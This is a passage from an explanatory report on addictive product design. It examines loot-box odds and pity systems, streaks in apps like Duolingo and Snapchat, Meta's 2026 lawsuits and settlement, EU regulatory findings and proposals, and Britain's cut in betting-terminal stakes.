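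The argument became more heated in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the science doesn't support such verdicts. It quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who believes "addiction" is the wrong word for the vast majority of users but may be right for the few who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives. She notes that researchers who favour the term point to loss of control and withdrawal-like symptoms. Their critics reply that the studies rely on self-reports, and that many heavy users aren't impaired unless they already had other problems.

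Nesi argues that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms responsible, so her position helps the companies less than *Techdirt*'s headline suggests. A finding that most users are fine doesn't rule out serious harm to a small minority, as happens with gambling machines.

Designers can still be responsible for heavy use that is habitual, because they choose many of the cues that trigger habits. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, so the economists' definition could include a habit that Anderson and Wood would not call an addiction.

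Allcott and colleagues suggest judging a feature by whether people would choose in advance to do without it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test autoplay, for example, by asking users today whether they want it next week.

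## Loot boxes, streaks and daily rewards in games and learning apps

Loot boxes in video games give random rewards, as slot machines do. A player who opens one might get a weapon, a costume or a footballer for their team. Many of the same games, and learning apps such as Duolingo, also reward people for coming back every day. Those daily rewards are usually predictable, so randomness doesn't explain their appeal.

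### What a 1% item costs

Suppose a game sells draws at $2 each, and every draw has a 1% chance of producing the item a player wants. This is a random-ratio schedule, so the player needs 100 draws on average, which cost $200. The chance of having nothing after n draws is:

**P(no item in n draws) = 0.99^n**

After 100 draws, 37% of players still won't have the item. One in 20 won't have it after 298 draws, or $596.

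Many games now limit these losing runs with a "pity" rule, which guarantees the item after a set number of failures. Gan (2022), in *Gacha Game*, traces the idea to Granblue Fantasy, which introduced it in 2016. If the game guarantees the item on draw 90, the average falls to:

**(1 − 0.99^90) / 0.01 ≈ 59.5 draws**

| | 1% chance on every draw | 1% chance, guaranteed on draw 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 100 | 59.5 |
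| Average cost at $2 a draw | $200 | $119 |
| Highest possible cost | No limit | $180 |

About 41% of players would fail 89 times and need the guarantee. The seller could raise the price to $3.36 a draw and earn as much per item as before, but the unluckiest players would then pay $302.

Sellers can lower the odds instead. In Genshin Impact, a draw costs about $2 and has a 0.6% chance of producing the top item, which is guaranteed by the 90th draw, according to Gan. If the odds stayed at 0.6% until then, 58% of players would get the item only through the guarantee, and the average would be 70 draws, or $139. Gan puts the equivalent constant chance at 1.6% per draw, or an average of about 62 draws, which would fit if the real odds rise before the guarantee.

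A guarantee also changes when it makes sense to stop. With a constant 1% chance, a player who has failed 80 times still faces an average of 100 more draws. If the 90th draw is guaranteed to win, the player needs at most 10 more, at an average cost of $19. The player is then right to believe that a prize is due, which would be a mistake at a slot machine. Even someone who regrets the first 80 draws may have a good reason to buy the rest, especially if the item is available for a limited time and the count won't carry over to the next event.

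Gan offers a theory of why sellers might choose either system. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight. On Gan's illustrative curve, a 1% chance counts as if it were 4.7%. Assuming no extra dislike of losing money, someone who values an item at $100 would then pay up to $4.70 for a draw worth $1 on average. If they keep buying at that price until they win, always believing that the next draw will be their last, they will pay about $470 on average for the $100 item.

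In this model, constant odds are the most profitable design for the seller when buyers don't foresee that they will keep buying. Buyers who do foresee it are put off by the small chance of an enormous bill, which they overweight, so the seller earns more by capping the bill. The industry's move from constant odds to guarantees would fit players learning to foresee their own behavior, but competition or bad publicity could also explain it. Gan did not test the theory on players' spending.

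Publishing the odds helps only if they are accurate, and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined three developers in 2018 for misleading players about theirs. Even a player who knows that the chance of winning an item is 1% may not realise how often someone can spend $200 without getting it. The return-to-player percentage on a slot machine has the same weakness.

### Near-misses and disappointing prizes

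In Counter-Strike, a player buys a key to open a box, and a wheel of possible prizes spins on the screen. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the game's maker, Valve, in February 2026. According to Courthouse News, she alleges that the wheel can stop next to a rare item, which makes players feel they almost won it, even though a random number generator on Valve's server determines the prize. Valve disputes her claims and points out that shops as well as games have long sold mystery boxes, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Valve Responds to the New York Attorney General Lawsuit* (2026).

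Other games build suspense without a wheel; in Overwatch, for example, the box shakes before it opens. *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants' arousal rose before they saw what they had won. Rare items also gave them a stronger urge to open more boxes.

British gamers interviewed for *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in* found drawn-out reveals exciting. Oscar acted out an opening that seemed to be leading to Ronaldo but turned out to be "some bum". Sharon said she got addicted to wondering which player she had got. These accounts make it plausible that near-miss animations lead players to buy another box, but they don't separate the effect of the near-miss from that of the rest of the reveal. The slot machine experiments described earlier found clearer effects of near-misses on the next bet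 than on how long people kept playing.

A loot box always contains something, unlike a slot machine spin that pays nothing, but the contents are often worth less than the price of the box. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, by Garea, Drummond and colleagues, cites research which found that more than 90% of people who sold their items on digital marketplaces got back less than they had paid. This resembles a loss disguised as a win, although many loot box items can't be sold, and some players value a costume for its own sake.

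### The link with problem gambling

Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found that people who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more symptoms of problem gambling. The average correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.38), which means that either measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Adjusting for studies that might be missing raised the estimate to 0.37. The results varied greatly between studies, and all the samples came from rich Western countries.

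In *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), Zendle and Cairns surveyed 1,172 players about their loot box spending in the previous month. Problem gamblers had spent an average of $38, compared with $11 among people without gambling problems. Problem gamblers accounted for about 35% of the spending, but they also made up 18% of the sample, which is too high a share for the sample to represent players in general.

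All 15 studies measured spending and gambling at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, gamblers might be drawn to loot boxes, or a taste for risk might lead people to both. Garea and colleagues argue that a reliable link is worrying in any case, because it means loot boxes either worsen gambling problems or take a disproportionate amount of money from people who already have them. The distinction still matters for policy, because age limits would do more good if loot boxes create new gamblers, and spending limits would do more good if loot boxes mostly attract existing ones.

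*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* examined the second possibility using the removal of loot boxes from the game Heroes of the Storm. After the removal, problem gamblers' average spending in the game fell from $84 to $48, while people without gambling problems averaged $8.47 both before and after. This suggests that random rewards had prompted some of the problem gamblers' spending. But the study included only 15 problem gamblers, and the nine players at moderate risk spent more afterwards, though that increase was not statistically significant.

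To test the first possibility, researchers have followed players who don't gamble. In a 2023 study of people aged 18 to 25, Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark found that those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. Spending on items that players could buy directly didn't predict this, so willingness to spend money in games doesn't by itself explain the result.

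*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) repeated the study in British Columbia, but the researchers had to discard many unreliable or possibly automated responses. Of the 54 non-gamblers who completed the follow-up, only seven had started gambling. With so few, the link between loot-box spending and starting to gamble was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the 2023 results as a starting point, each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 27% higher odds of starting. That estimate depends heavily on the earlier study, so it is weak independent confirmation.

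In the new data alone, loot-box spending predicted how much people later spent on gambling, while direct purchases did not after the researchers accounted for loot boxes. However, the "non-gamblers" were people who said they didn't currently gamble, and a large minority had gambled before, so some may have been returning to gambling.

The evidence is more consistent for teenagers than for adults. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 review, found five studies that followed adolescents over time, and in all five, purchases in games or exposure to gambling adverts predicted later gambling problems. Four studies of adults were evenly split. Two studies tested both directions and found that gaming predicted gambling but not the reverse.

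This evidence makes it more likely that loot boxes lead some young people to gamble, but it can't rule out a shared cause. A teenager who likes risk may buy loot boxes at 14 because buying them is easier than placing a bet. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026) also notes that researchers have rarely studied teenagers who play gacha games, the mobile games built around paid random draws.

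### Belgium's ban

Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes counted as gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them (Xiao, *Breaking Ban*). Xiao then examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold loot boxes for real money (Xiao, 2023, *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*). Reviewers had approved his method before any data existed (Peer Community in Registered Reports, *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*), so he couldn't have chosen it to get a striking figure.

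The figure does not measure how much Belgians spent on loot boxes or how much they would have spent without the ban. Some companies may have complied by removing their games, which would then be missing from the list. But anyone with an iPhone could easily buy a loot box, and Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

Illegal loot boxes still seem to be a problem in Belgium. A member of the Flemish Parliament raised the issue in March 2025 after researchers found that companies were advertising games with illegal loot boxes to Belgians on social media. According to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a Belgian court referred a case against Apple to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled.

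### Rewards for coming back

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has done something, and usually returns to zero after a missed day. Some apps sell streak repair, which restores the count. A daily login calendar gives players a prize each day they open a game, often with the best prize at the end. Other rewards expire unless the player collects them in time.

Suppose a calendar gives 10 coins a day for 27 days and 500 coins on day 28, and starts again whenever the player misses a day. Missing day 2 wastes one day of progress, while missing day 27 wastes 26, even though both days give the same 10 coins. The pressure to log in therefore grows as the month goes on. If the calendar waited for the player to return instead of starting again, most of that pressure would disappear.

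This daily reward calendar has no random element, and neither does a streak. A learner who finishes today's lesson knows that the count will go up by one, so intermittent reinforcement can't explain why people care about streaks. It also doesn't fit how people may react when a streak breaks. Animals that have been rewarded unpredictably tend to keep trying after the rewards stop, whereas someone who breaks a long streak may lose interest at once.

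The usual explanation for why streaks keep people coming back is loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than a gain of the same size. If losses count double, losing $10 feels as bad as winning $20 feels good. A message such as "Don't lose your 50-day streak" presents a skipped lesson as a loss, while "Practise today" does not.

Streaks could motivate people even without loss aversion. For someone with a 50-day streak, finishing today's lesson adds one day to the count, while skipping it erases 50. Even someone who weighs losses and gains equally would care more about losing 50 days than gaining one. An experiment to measure loss aversion would need to make the possible gain and loss the same size.

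A streak can also become a goal in its own right. *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reviews other proposed reasons for the appeal of streaks: they give an activity a simple rule, turn effort into a number, and satisfy a liking for consistency.

Apps often combine predictable and random rewards. A login calendar might give away a loot box, or a streak might get someone to open an app whose feed then keeps them there. The streak affects how often people open the app, and the random rewards may affect how long they stay.

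### Intact and broken streaks

Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks when someone they knew suddenly stopped bothering with something he had been tracking. Silverman told the University of Delaware that he said it no longer seemed important because he had forgotten to record it the week before.

*Keeping consumer streaks alive*, by Barasch and Silverman, describes seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants that compared people whose records showed an intact streak with people whose records showed a broken one. Some of the experiments used language exercises or word and number games. People who saw an intact streak were more likely to continue. The difference was larger when people blamed themselves for the break and smaller when they could repair it, according to *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023).

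Comparing intact with broken streaks doesn't show whether an app with streaks gets more use than one without them. An app might gain use from people on long streaks and lose as much from those who give up after breaking one. The educational site Khan Academy removed its streaks because it worried they could discourage learners, especially those who broke a streak for reasons outside their control.

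Aulagnon and colleagues tested the overall effect with 60,000 pupils in Peru who had used a maths app during the previous school year. For six weeks of the 2022 summer holidays, pupils received either messages about their streaks, personalised reminders, generic reminders or nothing. A streak meant completing the weekly exercises several weeks in a row.

| Messages | Used the app at least once | Average share of weeks used, among those who used it |
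|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Generic reminders | 6.7% | 34.2% |
| Personalised reminders | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Streak messages | 8.1% | 41.1% |

Personalised reminders were better at getting pupils to start, and streak messages seemed better at keeping them going. Overall use was similar in the two groups. The last column is less reliable because it compares only pupils who chose to use the app, and the messages affected which pupils did. Aulagnon and colleagues found no sign that pupils in the streak group stayed away longer after missing a week.

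The extra use was concentrated on days when messages arrived, so some of the effect attributed to streaks may come from the reminders. The streak and personalised groups both received two messages a week, while the generic group received one. A weekly streak in an optional summer programme is also much easier to keep than a daily one, and pupils had only six weeks to become attached to it.

### What Duolingo has published

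Duolingo has run far more experiments on streaks than academics have, but it has published only a small part of the results. Aulagnon and colleagues cite a test in which highlighting streaks raised the number of daily users by 1% and the share of people still using the app two weeks later by 3%. In another test, the app offered learners a "Streak Wager" at the end of a lesson, which let them bet in-app currency that they would keep a streak for a week. The share still using the app after seven days rose by 14%, though some of those learners may have stayed only until the bet paid off.

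Even a 1% rise is worth having for a company with tens of millions of users. A former employee explains in *Lessons From The Green Owl* that Duolingo generally launches a change only if it is neutral or positive on most of the measures it tracks. Each small gain builds on the last, creating a "ratchet effect".

Duolingo asks learners to commit to a streak of a certain length. In remarks collected by Lenny Distilled, Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages products for the company's retention team, said engagement went up when Duolingo added a button to decline. He attributed this to people having deliberately chosen the goal. He also said the company doesn't want to give people as much flexibility once they are on long streaks.

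These findings support different views of streaks. The success of the opt-out button suggests many learners want help sticking to a plan. Offering less flexibility to people with long streaks makes sense if the aim is a reliable daily habit, but it also gives the people with the most to lose less protection from a bad day.

### Snapstreaks and obligation

Unlike a Duolingo streak, which one person can keep alone, a Snapstreak on the messaging app Snapchat requires two people. It counts the consecutive days on which both friends have sent each other a photo or video. If either misses a day, both lose the streak, so a teenager with ten Snapstreaks who takes a day off can disappoint ten friends.

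Bits of Freedom's *New study reveals how young people are influenced by gamification features* (2026) reports on a questionnaire completed by 300 people aged 13 to 21 and interviews with eight young people. Bits of Freedom campaigns for stronger rules on such features, including in the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Of the questionnaire respondents, 86% kept Snapstreaks and 42% would get rid of the feature if they could choose, so at least 28% kept streaks but would rather not have the feature.

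Some users said breaking a long streak would waste the time they had put in, and others were afraid of letting a friend down. Among those with streaks, 51% would feel bad if the other person broke one, and 25% had paid €0.99 at least once to restore one. Two friends might both be relieved to stop, but neither wants to be the one who ends the streak. Students are caught in a larger version of this trap when they stay on Instagram because everyone else does.

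Most young people in the study were satisfied with the time they spent on Snapchat, but 26% thought it was too much. A third of those with streaks said the streaks affected their screen time. Many messaged their friends every day anyway, so their streaks grew as a result. Others opened the app just to extend a streak and then got distracted by something else.

van Essen and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *Snapchat streaks*, looked at how streaks relate to fear of missing out and problematic phone use among younger adolescents. An association of this kind is hard to interpret, because teenagers who worry more about being left out may keep more streaks in the first place. A better test would let randomly chosen groups of friends switch the feature off together, since a teenager who switches it off alone still has to explain the broken streaks.

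Silverman and Barasch found that the option to repair a streak keeps people from giving up, so it can help someone who was ill for a day. But a company that charges for repairs profits from a loss that its own rules created, and free repairs would help the user just as much.

### Whose goal does a streak serve?

A daily streak could help someone who wants to speak Spanish next year but may not feel like practising tonight, because it gives them a reason to do it now. *Behind the product*, a podcast episode about Duolingo's streaks, links to a talk by the company's co-founder Luis von Ahn on how to make learning as addictive as social media. That comparison is less damning than it sounds if the extra use teaches people a language they want to learn.

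A streak counts days, which are an imperfect measure of learning. A learner who does one two-minute lesson every day for four weeks has practised for 56 minutes and has a 28-day streak. Another who studies for 30 minutes on three days a week over the same four weeks has practised for six hours and may never have a streak longer than a day. Regular practice has benefits, but few teachers would expect the first learner to make more progress.

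Retention figures don't show whether learners are improving or just maintaining a streak. The Peruvian experiment also tested pupils' maths. Those who had received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had received no messages. But only about 1,500 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and streak messages made pupils more likely to take it, so the test takers in each group may have differed in motivation. The streak group's scores were also not significantly different from those of pupils who had received other reminders.

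Duolingo could run a stronger test by hiding the streak from some learners at random and giving everyone an independent language exam six months later, including those who had stopped using the app. The streak would be helping learners if those who saw it scored higher, but mainly helping the company if they used the app on more days without scoring higher.

Duolingo's records could provide clues sooner. Learners who are protecting a streak would tend to choose the shortest or easiest lesson, often just before midnight, and stop as soon as the count went up, while those who want to learn the language would be more likely to continue after the streak broke. Duolingo could also ask people in advance, when no streak is at risk, whether they want the streak feature next month, as Allcott and colleagues suggest for other features. If a learner says yes and keeps practising, the streak is helping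 them follow a plan, even if the nightly reminder is annoying. A learner who says no but still pays to repair the streak is closer to compulsive use, even though the reward was entirely predictable.

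## What court cases and regulators' investigations show about app design

Companies such as Duolingo and Meta choose which of their test results to publish. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private and make its executives answer questions about them. In 2026, American courts and the European Commission examined whether features such as infinite scroll and autoplay harm people.

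### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She testified that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia as she compared herself with others. She also testified that as a child she spent up to 16 hours a day on the platforms, according to Desmarais in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people*.

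Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, which they said made the apps a "digital casino". The companies pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and said her therapist had never noted social media as a factor in her problems. YouTube also argued that it was more like television than social media, and that Kaley had used it less as she got older.

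The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent, whether it had failed to warn of a danger it knew about, and whether its negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, so jurors could believe that abuse at home had harmed her and still find in her favour. They awarded her $3 million in compensation. After deciding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, they added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube's was 30% ($1.8 million).

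In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

Jurors can find a company negligent if they think it more likely than not that it was, and the jurors in Kaley's case were judging what had happened to one person. It was a test case for about 2,000 similar lawsuits, but people who sue over harm are unlikely to be typical users. The size of the award is also a poor measure of the harm, because the jurors were wary of giving one person a very large sum.

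The jury judged each platform's design as a whole, so the verdict doesn't show whether Kaley would have been better off without a particular feature such as autoplay. Her account is at least as much about filters and comparing herself with other people as about endless scrolling. Her trips to check for likes, which arrived unpredictably, are the part of it closest to intermittent reinforcement.

### What Meta wanted and what it knew

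Lawyers who sue over addictive design usually make three claims: that the company tried to increase use, that it knew this could do harm, and that its design caused the harm. The documents and testimony from these trials support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Internal documents in Kaley's case are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and tracked how well it kept them. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13. But most companies want customers to return, and neither document shows that Meta wanted people to use Instagram more than they themselves wanted to.

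Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who is now one of the company's public critics, testified in August in a separate trial brought by four states. He said Meta cared about how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental health. He told the jury that Meta earns nothing from people once they put its apps down, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

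According to the privacy campaigners at EPIC, the states also relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages to argue that the company understood the risks to children. Newspapers had reported since 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. Meta called the states' claims "unsubstantiated", and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied hiding safety information from the public (ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026)).

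Evidence that Meta knew Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies would not show that the company knew infinite scroll made them use the app compulsively. Posts about dieting could upset even a girl who looked at Instagram for ten minutes a day and stopped whenever she meant to.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Los Angeles jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using a product if it gave them a bad experience. The gamblers and students described earlier continued for other reasons, such as escaping their troubles or keeping up with friends, so continued use is weak evidence of a good experience.

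Tennessee also took Meta to trial. The technologist who had released infinite scroll in 2006 told the jury that he needed "less than 10 lines of code" to create a time delay that let him stop scrolling (Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*). His testimony is relevant to negligence because it suggests that Meta could have tried a safer design with almost no effort. The study of the app one sec, described earlier, is better evidence that delays work, because he was describing only his own experience. Tennessee then resolved its claims by joining the settlement that Meta reached with most states in August.

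Proving that a feature causes compulsive use would require experiments, which Meta is better placed to run than anyone else. It could turn off autoplay for a random group of teenagers and record whether they used the app less at night and whether they liked the change. If Meta has already run such tests, the results would be much better evidence of causation than memos about attracting tweens.

### Meta's settlement with the states

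In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed features that drive compulsive use among children and misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying a week later, and the next day Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories.

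Meta will pay the states about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.2 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Even the higher amount averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year of payments. A federal judge approved the deal the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

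The main design change is a limit of two hours a day for users under 18, counted across Instagram and Facebook together. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls it a "hard cap". Teenagers can't remove it, but a parent can, for a day, a week, a month or indefinitely. Messaging and videos at least 22 minutes long don't count toward the limit, so a teenager who has reached it can still watch a long video.

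The apps must show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day. From midnight to 6am, they must block almost everything except messaging unless a parent lifts the block. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and stop them from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. If the three rival companies adopt equivalent rules, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app.

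Infinite scroll will remain under Meta's teen social media settlement. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, said it was among the features the deal did not address (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The time limit and interruptions give teenagers places to stop, but the feed otherwise works as before.

Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement is weak evidence that the states were right. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible, but even a 2% chance of it would mean an expected loss of $28 billion, well above the cost of the deal. Meta may also have wanted to avoid weeks of further testimony.

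New Mexico did not join the settlement, and its case went to trial. In March a jury imposed $375 million in penalties, though that trial was largely about Meta's failure to protect children from predators and its misleading claims about safety. In August a judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The order also limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta said it would appeal. A judge's finding after a trial is better evidence than a settlement, but a "mental health crisis" has many possible causes, and the finding doesn't measure how much any one feature contributed.

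A second trial over harm to individual young people was due to start in Los Angeles in the autumn. Meta settled during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with two plaintiffs on 2 November, and the trial ended (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The case therefore produced no verdict on whether the apps caused the harm.

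The settlement with the states may eventually produce better evidence than the trials did. Meta must introduce the interruptions by late December 2026 and the daily limit by late February 2027. It must also give an independent auditor data on how well the interruptions work, with separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. If Meta doesn't apply the limit in Florida, which stayed out of the deal, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring states. But the public will see only summaries of the audits. Meta (2026) also warns that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so more time on TikTok could offset any drop in time on Instagram.

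### The European Commission's findings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, and the European Commission can act without proving that an app harmed a particular person.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission argued that some of these features, by constantly "rewarding" users with new content, fuel the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain on "autopilot". It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children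 spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts. Its argument about reward is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on a real platform. There is better support for its complaint that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people couldn't immediately override the limits that reduced use.

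In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four features. It said Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). Meta says it has given teenagers automatic protections since it launched Teen Accounts in 2024. The Commission's demands of TikTok go further on infinite scroll than Meta's American settlement does:

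| Feature | What the Commission wants from TikTok | What Meta agreed to for American teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Disable it over time | Keep it, but interrupt long use |
| Autoplay | No specific change announced | Let teenagers or their parents turn it off |
| Push notifications | No specific change announced | Mute most of them overnight and during school hours |
| Personalised feed | Adapt the recommender system | Offer a chronological feed as an option |

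In November, the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok's For You feed, the stream of recommended videos. It said the feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content through a "rabbit hole effect". TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The complaint is mainly about the content people see, rather than the compulsive viewing at issue in February.

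None of these findings is final. The companies can still respond, and the Commission may change its mind.

### Is a feed speech?

Kaley's lawyers had to separate the design of the apps from the posts on them, and critics can reasonably object that the two are hard to separate. Infinite scroll wouldn't keep people on an app without posts they wanted to see, and choosing which posts to show them resembles the work of a newspaper editor, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. If a company can owe damages because people find its selection too compelling, it has a reason to make the feed duller for everyone or to drop lawful posts that might upset someone.

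Meta (2025) sued on First Amendment grounds over a California law that restricts personalised feeds. In its complaint, the company emphasised that billions of people use its services to share ideas and discuss subjects such as politics and public health.

Courts have so far not consistently accepted the objection that Section 230 or free-speech protections shield app design from legal claims. PPC Land reports that Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Meta's design, and that a federal judge ruled in August that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. Higher courts may disagree with these rulings.

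The free-speech objection is much stronger for some features than for others. A ranking system determines which posts people see, so a jury that finds it defective is close to judging an editor's choices. Muting notifications at night or turning off autoplay applies equally to every post, regardless of content. A rule limited to such features would raise fewer free-speech problems, but it would not cover the ranking system that learns what keeps each person watching.

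### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would regulate some of these features directly. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would give users an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes for minors. It would also prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, whereas the new one would cover every business with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026)).

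An off switch for features like autoplay would help people who already want to cut down, much as the optional time limits did in that experiment. But people who open an app out of habit may never look for the switch. Turning the features off by default would reach them too, and anyone who wanted autoplay could turn it back on.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief published before the proposal, that addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that loses one addictive feature will look for another with the same effect. The proposal would let the Commission add to the list of banned deceptive designs without a new law, which might help it keep up with such replacements.

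For games, the ban would cover paid loot boxes and "pay-to-win" items, which give paying players an advantage. Games would have to show the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency. If a game is directed at minors, or the seller knows that minors use it, virtual currency would be off by default for minors until a parent approved it.

Petrov (2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*) thinks the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors. If only games made for children counted, a 15-year-old could still buy loot boxes in many popular titles. A broad definition would affect much of the industry. Steininger (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*) reports a "huge outcry" from games companies because the draft would heavily regulate the core of the free-to-play business.

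Enforcement will matter as much as the definition, because most of Belgium's highest-grossing iPhone games were still selling loot boxes after the country banned them. Under the new proposal, the Commission could itself investigate widespread cross-border violations and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

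## What happened when stakes, speed and spending were limited

Gambling rules change machines for everyone who plays them, including people who would never volunteer for an experiment. But a rule that covers a whole country usually leaves no comparison group, and total spending can fall even if people who lose heavily carry on as before.

### From £100 to £2 in British betting shops

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touchscreen machines in British betting shops, best known for roulette. Players could once stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*, while the limit on the next most popular machines was £2. In April 2019 the government cut the terminals' limit to £2 as well.

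Roulette has 37 numbers but pays as if it had 36, so its return to player is 97.3%. One game every 20 seconds makes 180 an hour. The loss-per-hour formula then gives:

| Game | Stake | Games an hour | Return to player | Expected loss an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette before the cut | £100 | 180 | 97.3% | £486 |
| Terminal roulette after the cut | £2 | 180 | 97.3% | £9.72 |
| A typical slot machine | £2 | 600 | 92% | £96 |

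The cut reduced a roulette player's maximum expected loss by 98%. But at the same stake, a slot machine costs about ten times as much an hour as roulette. The Independent warned at the time that slots could take money just as quickly at much lower stakes, because they are faster and pay back less. Players can expect to lose £96 an hour on £2 slots, and to lose that much on roulette they would have to stake nearly £20 a spin. Anyone who had been staking less than that on roulette and switched to £2 slots could have lost more.

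An earlier, milder rule had achieved little. From 2015, players needed an account or staff permission to stake more than £50. In *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, Forrest and McHale (2017) found that players moved to stakes just under £50 and probably suffered similar harm.

The £2 limit had a much bigger effect. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) show what happened to operators' takings after prizes, which are the same as players' losses:

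| Type of gambling | Change in the year to March 2020 |
|---|---|
| High-stake terminal games (category B2) | Down £1.2 billion (99%) |
| Machines already limited to £2 (category B3) | Up £435 million (39.5%) |
| Online gambling | Up £426 million (8.1%) |

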